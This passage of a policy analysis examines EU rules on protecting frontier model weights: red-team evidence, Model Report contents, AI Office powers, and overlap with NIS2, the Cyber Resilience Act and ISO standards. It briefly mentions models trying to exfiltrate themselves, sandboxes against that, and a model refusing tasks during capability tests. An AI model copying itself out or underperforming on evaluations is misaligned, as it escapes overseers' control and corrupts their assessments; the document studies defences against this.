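Outside review would therefore have been the better default for security too, with strict rules on who sees the findings. The present wording still has some effect if "inadequate" means inadequate for the provider's own Security Goal. A company defending against foreign intelligence services needs people who know how those services operate, and few private security teams can show that they have enough such people.

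Outside reviewers hired by a Signatory may not count as independent, because the Code's glossary requires an independent party to have no financial dependence on the Signatory. An ordinary fee shouldn't count as dependence, since otherwise no paid reviewer could qualify, but a small firm that earns half its income from the Signatory probably wouldn't be independent.

### What a failed attack proves

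A red team that reaches the weights provides much stronger evidence about security than one that fails. Suppose five testers with no inside help copy a dummy file out of the weight store in a month. If the company's goal is to stop ten professionals who have several months, it has not met that goal, at least until it closes the route the testers used.

A failed test attack is weak evidence of good security, partly because companies run so few exercises. If every attack had a 50% chance of success, a company that ran four a year would see all four fail about 6% of the time. To be 95% confident that the chance of success was below 5%, it would need about 59 failures in a row, assuming that the attempts were independent and equally difficult. If each attempt cost EUR 1 million, the budget of the Code's outside attacker, all 59 would cost EUR 59 million, and the defences would change long before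 the last attempt.

Exercises are also likely to be smaller than the attacks they imitate. For example, five testers working for one month do five person-months of work, while ten attackers working for six months do 60.

A company can narrow this gap by giving testers what a stronger attacker might have obtained. It can share designs and source code to save them months of exploration. It can also start them inside the network with an engineer's laptop and login, or give them administrator rights on one server to imitate the use of an unknown software flaw. If they still can't reach the weights, that is some evidence that an attacker with far more money would also fail.

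Testing each layer separately helps as well. If testers get through the outer defences in three out of ten attempts and, starting inside those, get through the inner defences in two out of ten, the chance of getting through both is about 6%. This estimate assumes that the layers fail independently, so it would be far too low if the same administrator password opened both.

No affordable exercise can reproduce a state's wiretaps or a spy who has worked at the company for years. A provider that claims to stop such attackers therefore has to argue mainly from the design of its defences and use tests to check particular steps of the argument. The Code's word "assurance" allows this because it doesn't mean proof. But the claim "our red team did not reach the weights" should not persuade the AI Office unless the provider also states in its Model Report who the testers were, how long they had and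 where they started.

### The evidence in the Model Report

The Code doesn't expressly require a report to include those details. Measure 7.3(3), which covers the Security Goal and the defences meant to achieve it, doesn't mention test results. For model evaluations, by contrast, the provider must hand over all relevant results, explain the scoring and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A provider could therefore report frequent red-teaming without mentioning that testers reached the model weights in the last exercise, although it would then struggle to explain honestly how its defences met the Security Goal.

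Measure 7.4 fills part of the gap by requiring providers to send the AI Office any available reports from independent external security reviews. A provider that has commissioned several reviews cannot send only the most favorable report. But the requirement applies only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and a provider that never commissions a review has no report to send.

The provider must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, redacted only where national security laws require it. If the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the full report may arrive up to 15 business days late. An interim report must explain why the systemic risks are acceptable, but it doesn't have to include the security section. Customers could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the Office reads how the provider protects it.

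For its most capable models on the market, a provider must update the report at least every six months. It can skip this update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (such as its access to tools) haven't changed, even if it has moved the weights to a different cloud host. The provider must also update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for acceptable risk. If a red team managed to copy the weights, that would normally provide such grounds.

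The Framework contains less detail about security. In its yearly assessment of the Framework, the provider must record any failures to follow it and why they happened. The provider must send the AI Office each updated Framework, but the Code doesn't expressly require it to send the assessment.

### What companies have published

Public summaries of Model Reports can be high-level and omit sensitive details (Measure 10.2), so Signatories have published more about whether they run security tests than about the results.

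OpenAI announced in March 2025 that the security firm SpecterOps would run simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. In October 2025 Google opened a bug bounty for its AI products, with rewards of up to $30,000. Eligible attacks include theft of confidential model parameters. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy in force in May 2025, Anthropic expected its security audits to include independent testing by expert red-teamers. None of these documents reports how successful any testers were.

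Companies publish much more about how they test models. For example, OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that when the model refused a dangerous task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted it as able to do the task, as Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*.

A company should keep its list of unrepaired faults secret, but it could publish how many exercises it ran in a year, how many person-months the testers had, what access they started with and how long its security team took to notice them. These details would help outsiders compare companies without showing a thief how to reach the weights.

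### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office can use its powers under the Act to investigate beyond the Model Report. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as three increasingly severe steps: requesting information, evaluating the model and requiring the provider to act.

Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can request the documents a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. These could include full red-team reports, lists of unresolved faults and records of who has access to the model weights. The Commission can fine the provider for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

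If that information is insufficient, *Article 92* of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate the model directly or through independent experts. It is less clear whether the Office can inspect the infrastructure. Article 92 mentions access to the model through software interfaces or other technical means, including source code, but not access to networks or buildings.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may also include the weights and "the infrastructure used for hosting the general-purpose AI model", and may extend to every level of access that the provider's employees have. The regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

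A provider could object that an implementing regulation can fill in the details of an existing power but cannot create a new one. On that view, evaluators could use the hosting servers to study the model, but not to audit the company's security. The Commission could reply that Article 92 allows evaluations to assess compliance with the provider's obligations, and that protecting the infrastructure is one of them.

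The Commission has the better argument for remote technical access, and could probably require a login to the hosting servers to check whether the stored weights are encrypted, who has administrator rights and whether a test copy triggers an alert. Its case for entering a data centre against the provider's wishes is much weaker. JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*, a 2024 analysis by the law firm Orrick, points out that the Act gives the Commission no direct power to carry out inspections or interviews for general-purpose models, whereas the EU's laws on large digital platforms do give it such powers. The Office could ask for photographs, inspection records or a voluntary visit, and draw conclusions from a refusal.

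These powers apply to the provider and not to its cloud host. A provider that rents data centres therefore needs a contract with the host that lets the provider grant the access the Commission requests.

Giving the Commission deep access also creates a security risk. The Commission can require a provider to switch off logs that would track its evaluators, to the extent needed to keep the evaluation confidential. An outside expert could then have an employee's access without being logged, which insider controls are meant to prevent. The regulation requires the Commission to assess experts' security protocols before it appoints them, but the background checks in Appendix 4.4 cover only the Signatory's employees and contractors. Encrypting the logs with a key that only the Commission holds would be safer than switching them off.

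Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its obligations, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them legally binding. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, based on an initial finding that the provider has broken the Act. If a provider protects its model's weights poorly, an order to fix its security would usually help more than taking the model off the market.

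### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

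Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know whether companies had good cybersecurity and good physical protection for their models' infrastructure. She said the main point was how they prevented people or AI from stealing a model. These questions closely follow Article 55(1)(d), and the mention of AI stealing a model matches the Code's inclusion of self-exfiltration among insider threats. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get and what companies do with outside safety recommendations. Virkkunen did not tell Euractiv whether companies had to hand over red-team results.

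The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Far fewer probably had to answer the questions about theft. Euractiv links that figure to questions about copyright, and Virkkunen said the security requests did not go to every provider because the Commission was already in close contact with some. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes such requests as a step before a possible formal investigation. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine.

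The AI Office needs specialists to evaluate the answers. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that just over 40 of the Office's staff worked on AI safety, many with a background in cybersecurity. These staff also have to assess biological risks, loss of control and manipulation. Christoph considers the Office significantly under-resourced and cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

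Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier AI companies. A resident team could watch a red-team exercise and see which alerts the company ignored, instead of reading a summary months later. Its members would also learn where the defences were weakest, so an intelligence service would have good reason to recruit one of them.

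## Overlap with NIS2, the Cyber Resilience Act and ISO standards

Many companies with a systemic-risk model already run a security programme for other reasons. A national cybersecurity authority may supervise them, or large customers may require an ISO certificate. Some of that work counts towards compliance with Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act, but the other requirements protect different things.

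NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, mainly protects services that society depends on, such as electricity, hospitals and cloud computing, from disruption. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, protects the people and companies that buy digital products. Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act protects the public from what someone could do with a stolen model.

The most important event for Article 55(1)(d) to prevent is the theft of a model's weights. If a thief copied the weights and changed nothing else, the service and app would keep working, customers' data would be untouched, and customers would notice nothing. If a flood took the company's data centre offline for two days, the company would have a NIS2 problem even though its weights were safe. A flaw in the app that let strangers read users' conversations would fall under the CRA.

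### When an AI provider falls under NIS2

NIS2 (*Directive (EU) 2022/2555*, 2022) has no category for AI developers. It applies to organisations of listed types that are at least medium-sized, which generally means 50 or more employees. Frontier developers are large enough, so coverage depends on whether they provide a listed service.

The most likely category is cloud computing. Article 6 of NIS2 defines it as a digital service that gives customers remote access to a shared pool of computing resources, which they can administer on demand and which grows or shrinks with their needs. Recital 33 lists software and applications among those resources, and software as a service among the types of cloud service.

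A model sold through an API (an interface that lets customers' programs send it requests) fits this definition well. A customer opens an account, creates access keys and buys more capacity without speaking to anyone. The provider serves many customers from the same machines and shifts capacity between them as demand changes. The definition still applies if the provider rents those machines from a larger cloud company, which has NIS2 duties of its own.

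A consumer chatbot is harder to classify as a cloud service, since its users only type questions and don't administer anything. NIS2 also has separate categories for search engines and online marketplaces, which it would hardly need if every program used over the internet were a cloud service. But most frontier developers also sell API access, so they rarely need to settle whether a chatbot alone would qualify.

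A developer does not fall under NIS2 just by running a data centre for its own purposes, because recital 35 excludes in-house data centres. But if it falls under NIS2 because of another service it provides, Article 21 covers all the network and information systems it uses for its operations, including a training cluster that no customer connects to.

A laboratory that sells no online service could still qualify as a research organisation. Recital 36 of NIS2 describes these as entities that mainly do applied research or experimental development to exploit the results commercially. This could include a company that trains models and licenses them, but not one that mainly sells finished products.

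NIS2 applies to American cloud providers that offer services in the EU, even if their security teams are in the United States. A cloud provider falls under the jurisdiction of the member state where it mainly makes its cybersecurity decisions. If it makes them outside the EU, jurisdiction falls to the member state where it carries out its security operations or, failing that, the one where it has the most employees. A provider with no EU establishment must appoint a representative there.

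The AI Act almost certainly doesn't replace NIS2 for a provider's models, so a company covered by both laws has to comply with both. Under Article 4 of NIS2, sector-specific EU laws take precedence over NIS2 if their requirements are equivalent, as those of DORA, the EU's financial-sector law, are for banks. Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act is a single sentence and contains nothing equivalent to NIS2's rules on suppliers, backups or crisis management.

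### What NIS2 requires

Article 21 of NIS2 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures against all hazards, including attacks, fire and power failure. It lists ten areas, among them incident handling, supply-chain security, encryption, staff security and multi-factor authentication. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets out the details for cloud providers and several other digital businesses. It applies directly, without the national legislation that NIS2 needs.

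The regulation's rule on background verification is the closest match to Appendix 4 of the Code. Point 10.2 requires companies to define which roles need background verification and to complete it before a person starts in one. The checks may cover criminal records and past professional duties (Recital 22). The rule also covers direct suppliers where applicable, and it applies "to the extent feasible" and with regard to applicable laws and ethics. For a provider that is also a cloud company, the regulation gives background checks a firmer basis in binding law than Article 55 does, though data-protection limits still apply.

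In several areas the NIS2 rules are stricter than the Code:

- **Suppliers.** Companies must assess their direct suppliers' weaknesses and put security terms in contracts. Appendix 4 has no objective for suppliers.
- **Removable media.** Companies must technically block USB sticks and similar devices unless there is an organisational reason to allow them. The Code requires only "policies" on their use.
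- **Departing staff.** Companies must change access rights when someone leaves and recover any equipment or files the person holds.
- **Management.** Directors must approve the security measures, supervise them and take training, and they can be held liable for infringements.

The regulation has no equivalent of confidential computing, limits on how much data can leave the servers that hold model weights, or sandboxes that prevent a model from exfiltrating itself. It is based on general information security standards, which treat a model like any other valuable file.

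Article 21 of NIS2 also lets companies consider the cost of security measures and their own size, whereas the Code ties proportionality to systemic risk. A national authority could still demand strong protection for model weights, because Article 21 also refers to the "societal and economic impact" of incidents. But the article's stated purpose is to limit harm to the company's systems, the recipients of its services and other services, and the victims of an attack planned with a stolen model may be none of these.

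The two sets of aims can conflict over backups. A company wants copies of its model in several places to keep a service running after a fire, but as few copies as possible to prevent theft. It can satisfy both aims by encrypting the backup, storing the key elsewhere and recording the copy in its registry, but disaster recovery staff have to know that the registry exists.

### The 2026 proposals

On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed a package that would amend NIS2 and replace the EU's Cybersecurity Act, which governs the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA and European security certificates. The Commission's *Proposal for a Directive as regards simplification measures* (2026) describes the NIS2 changes as targeted amendments to make the law clearer, partly by simplifying the rules on jurisdiction. A separate proposal would create a single entry point for incident reports.

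The change most relevant to AI providers is a European certificate for an organisation's cybersecurity, which, according to the European Parliament's summary, companies under NIS2 could obtain to make compliance easier. The certificate could save a provider a good deal of paperwork with national authorities, but it would not show that the provider meets its Security Goal unless the scheme also tested the provider's defences against the attackers specified in that goal.

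The NIS2 amendments were at first reading in the European Parliament in June 2026, according to the legislative tracker BILL (*Amending the NIS 2 Directive as regards simplification measures*, 2026). The National Law Review reports that the new Cybersecurity Act would apply as soon as it is approved, while member states would have a year to write the NIS2 changes into national law.

### Whether a model is a product under the Cyber Resilience Act

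The CRA covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software that connects to a device or network. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. The law firm summarises guidance that the Commission adopted on 27 July 2026, which is not binding but resolves many of the questions that matter to AI companies.

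| What the provider supplies | Product under the CRA? | Does Commitment 6 still apply to the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| A weights file that anyone can download free | Probably not | No |
| Weights and the program that runs them, installed at a bank | Yes | Yes |
| A phone app that relies on the provider's own model servers | Yes, including the servers' work for the app | Yes |
| A model available only through a website or API | No | Yes |

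(The last column assumes that the exemption for weaker models does not apply.)

The downloadable file is the most doubtful case. The CRA defines software as the part of an information system that "consists of computer code". The March draft of *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) explains that this can mean instructions a processor executes directly or instructions in a programming language. Weights fit neither description because they are numbers that a separate program reads.

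The opposing argument is that the weights determine almost everything the program does, and that the program is useless without them. That is a good reason to treat weights as part of the product when a company supplies them with the program, but it is less convincing when the company supplies only a file of numbers. Some older file formats for weights can also contain code that runs when someone opens the file, and a company that uses one would find it harder to deny that it is distributing software.

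If weights count as software, a free release may still fall outside the CRA as open-source software not placed on the market. To qualify, its source code must be public, and its licence must let everyone use, modify and redistribute it. Many "open" models have licences that restrict some uses. A company may also lose this exemption if it uses the free release to earn money from other products or services, which is a common reason for publishing a model.

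The guidance is clearer about remote software. A product has to reach the user, for example through download or installation, so software that people only access over the internet normally falls outside the CRA. A phone app is a product, and the CRA also covers its "remote data processing", meaning processing at a distance that the manufacturer designed or is responsible for and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. A chatbot app can't answer requests without its model, so the servers that run the model are probably covered.

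As a result, the CRA can cover the same servers when they answer a request from the provider's app but not when they answer the same request from a web browser. If an unrelated start-up builds an app on the provider's API, the app is a product, but the model servers are not part of it because the start-up did not develop them.

The CRA has some bearing on the security of model servers, but very little on the places where weights are most exposed before release. Orrick reports that the guidance excludes systems a manufacturer uses for its own operations, such as building and testing software. Training clusters and archives of old weights probably fall into that category.

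The CRA and the Code overlap most in the installation at the bank. The Code requires the Signatory to protect the weights from theft because they are unreleased, and the CRA requires the manufacturer to protect the bank from flaws in the installed software because it is a product. The CRA requires security support for at least five years unless customers are likely to use the product for less time, but the model could become exempt from Commitment 6 within months if a more capable open model appears.

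Article 12 of the CRA links compliance with the CRA to compliance with the AI Act, but only for high-risk AI systems. If such a system is also a product under the CRA and meets the CRA's essential requirements, the law treats it as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates this. The CRA has no equivalent provision for Article 55 of the AI Act. A provider could make a secure chatbot app and still keep the model's weights on a badly protected server. The Commission may issue further guidance on how the two laws interact.

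### What an ISO certificate shows

ISO/IEC 27001 is the best-known international standard for information security. It sets requirements for a management system, which is the set of procedures a company uses to find, assess and treat its security risks. To obtain a certificate, a company goes through roughly these steps:

1. It decides which parts of the business the system will cover.
2. It assesses the risks there and sets its own criteria for accepting them.
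3. It chooses controls, compares them with a reference list of 93, and justifies leaving any out.
4. It runs the system, audits itself and corrects what it finds.
5. An outside auditor checks whether the system meets the standard and whether the company follows it.

A certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks in between. It is good evidence that a company manages security systematically. But the standard does not specify which attackers the company must defend against, or require the auditor to test the defences by trying to steal something. A company could pass with a well-documented decision to accept a risk that is unacceptable under the Code.

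A certificate's scope matters just as much. A certificate that covers "the customer API and its support team" provides no evidence about the security of the training cluster. Anyone relying on a certificate should therefore read its scope and the list of controls the provider left out.

An ISO audit might also serve as one of the "independent external security reviews" in Appendix 4.5, but only if it covered the systems that hold the weights and tested whether their defences work against the attackers in the Security Goal. An ordinary certification audit is unlikely to meet both conditions.

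Three other documents deal with AI more directly:

| Document | What it covers | Status | Use for protecting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages the development and use of AI, including responsibilities and effects on people | Published in 2023; companies can obtain certificates | Slight, since security is only one of many concerns |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Threats specific to AI, such as poisoned data and copying a model through its answers | Reached the stage of a draft international standard in 2025 | Useful advice, but written as guidance, so it offers no requirements to certify against |
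| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline security for AI models and systems, from design to disposal, in 13 principles | European Standard, developed from a 2025 technical specification | Closest in subject, but a baseline for AI of all kinds |

The baseline from ETSI, one of the three bodies that write European standards, includes tracking and protecting assets such as models, securing the supply chain and disposing of models safely. A provider that followed it would have made a reasonable start on the Code's Appendix 4. Because the baseline has to suit ordinary businesses as well as frontier developers, it does not require defences against the attackers the Code describes, a team of ten professionals with EUR 1 million.

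### Relying on standards under the Code

Under recital (d) of the Code, Signatories "may be able to rely on international standards to the extent they cover" the chapter's provisions. Reliance therefore depends on whether a standard covers each provision. If a Signatory's own procedure requires a review of access rights every six months, an ISO auditor's check of that control can support its case that it carries out those reviews, but the audited control cannot substitute for meeting a provision that the standard does not address.

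Under Measure 7.3, a Signatory's Model Report must explain how its defences meet the Security Goal, including how far they align with relevant international standards or other guidance, such as RAND's levels. Writing only "we are ISO 27001 certified" would give the AI Office too little detail, because it needs to know which systems the certificate covers and which Appendix 4 objectives the certified controls support.

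### The presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard has a much stronger legal effect than an international one, because companies that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the law. The European Commission explains in its FAQ that this presumption shifts the burden of proof to the authorities.

A standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the Commission formally requests it from the European standards bodies and they write it, often starting from an international standard. The Commission then checks it against the law and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. ISO/IEC 27001 has not gone through this process for the AI Act, so it does not give a presumption under the Act. Neither does ETSI's baseline, even though it is a European Standard. For quality management, the Commission asked for a new standard because the aims and definitions of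 ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the Act's.

Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, general-purpose models that conform to harmonised standards are in principle presumed to meet the obligations those standards cover, including the obligations for systemic-risk models. Article 55(2) repeats this presumption for the duties in Article 55.

No harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists, and there is no public sign that the Commission has requested one. The Commission's FAQ lists cybersecurity among ten areas in which it has asked for standards, but says the current work "focus[es] specifically on high-risk AI systems". The standardisation request also refers to high-risk systems. Once finished, the cybersecurity standard should help companies show that a high-risk system, such as a recruitment tool, resists manipulation as Article 15 requires. It could give a presumption of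 conformity with Article 55(1)(d) only if it also covered the duty in that provision.

A standard for protecting model weights is probably years away. The Commission first requested standards under the AI Act in 2023, before the Act was final, and in 2026 the first ones were still expected that year, according to its FAQ. The delay has some advantages. There is no consensus yet on what would stop a state attacker, so a standard written now could lock in weak protection. Companies that met it would be presumed to comply with the Act, and the AI Office would find it harder to demand more from them.

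The CRA's presumption of conformity is separate and comes from harmonised standards rather than Commission guidance, as the unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu points out. A standard for the security of connected products would not give a provider any presumption about its stored model weights.

### One company under all the rules

Suppose a company in Lyon has 600 employees and has signed the Code. It sells a systemic-risk model through an API and a phone app, and it has installed a copy at one bank. It trains its models in its own data centre. The company complies with NIS2, and its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers the whole business. (The company is invented.)

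The company's API makes it a cloud provider under NIS2, and because it has more than 250 employees, it is an "essential entity", the category subject to the closest supervision. The app and the installation at the bank are products under the CRA. The table shows what the other rules already require of the company for five measures from Appendix 4.

| Measure in Appendix 4 | NIS2 and its implementing regulation | CRA | ISO/IEC 27001 |
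|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of every device and location that stores weights | Inventory of assets, in as much detail as appropriate | Nothing for internal copies | Inventory of assets |
| Encryption with 256-bit security and keys on a TPM | Encryption policy, with strength based on the company's own classification | Protection of data in the product, for example by encryption | Rules on encryption and keys |
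| Background checks for access to weights | Checks for roles the company designates | Nothing | Screening of staff |
| Hardened interfaces, for example with output limits | Access controls and traffic monitoring, but no output limit | Fewer openings for attack, but no output limit | Controls against data leaks, but no set limit |
| Sandboxes against self-exfiltration | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Separation of development, test and live systems |

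Background checks need the least extra work. The company already has a procedure and only has to make sure that its list of designated roles includes everyone who can reach the weights or might reasonably gain access, including people who would be easy to miss, such as an administrator of the login system.

An asset inventory that satisfies NIS2 may not satisfy the Code. NIS2 lets the company list its storage cluster as a single asset, even if the cluster holds 40 copies of the model saved during training, whereas the Code requires the company to account for each copy. Similarly, if the company's encryption policy classes the weights as "confidential" and approves 128-bit encryption for them, the company would have to upgrade the encryption or justify a substitute.

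Output limits, sandboxes and confidential computing need new engineering. A general security team has little reason to consider how many gigabytes a model server should be able to send out in a month, or whether software running on the company's own computers might try to copy itself.

The company also has no Security Goal yet. Its NIS2 risk analysis and ISO risk register may both list "theft by external attackers" without specifying how many people or how much time those attackers have, or whether they work for a state. Until the company specifies this, neither it nor a tester can judge whether its controls are strong enough. The company must also connect the theft of its weights to the harm the model could do, which requires model evaluations that neither the NIS2 authority nor the ISO auditor will have asked for.

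Reusing the existing work still makes sense. The company can keep one list of controls, add the missing measures, and mark which law or standard each one serves. A separate programme for the Code of Practice would probably leave two teams maintaining different access lists for the same servers.

### Reporting one theft to several authorities

If the company discovers that someone has copied its weights, several deadlines start at once. Article 3 of the implementing regulation treats the loss of trade secrets as a significant incident, and secret weights with commercial value will normally count as trade secrets.

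| Deadline | Report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. | Early warning under NIS2 | National incident-response team or authority |
| Thursday, 9 a.m. | Fuller notification under NIS2 | The same |
| Saturday | Initial report under Measure 9.3 of the Code | AI Office |
| One month after the fuller notification | Final report under NIS2 | National incident-response team or authority |
| 60 days after the company resolves the incident | Final report under the Code | AI Office |

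The company may owe further reports under the CRA if the theft also compromised the security of its app, and under the GDPR if the thief took personal data. The first NIS2 report is short, and in it the company mainly has to indicate whether it suspects a malicious act or effects in other countries. In the Code's report, the company has to describe the chain of events and the resulting harm as far as it knows them. The company should prepare both forms in advance, because the people who can fill them in will be busy responding to the theft.

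NIS2 may also help with a gap in the AI Office's powers. Under the AI Act, the Commission probably cannot enter the company's data centre without its consent, but Article 32 of NIS2 lets the national authority inspect essential entities on site. Its inspectors would be checking compliance with NIS2, so they might never ask about output limits or sandboxes, but they could still find an unlocked server room or an unencrypted backup. If the company received a written report of the inspection, the AI Office could request it under Article 91 as information relevant to Article 55.
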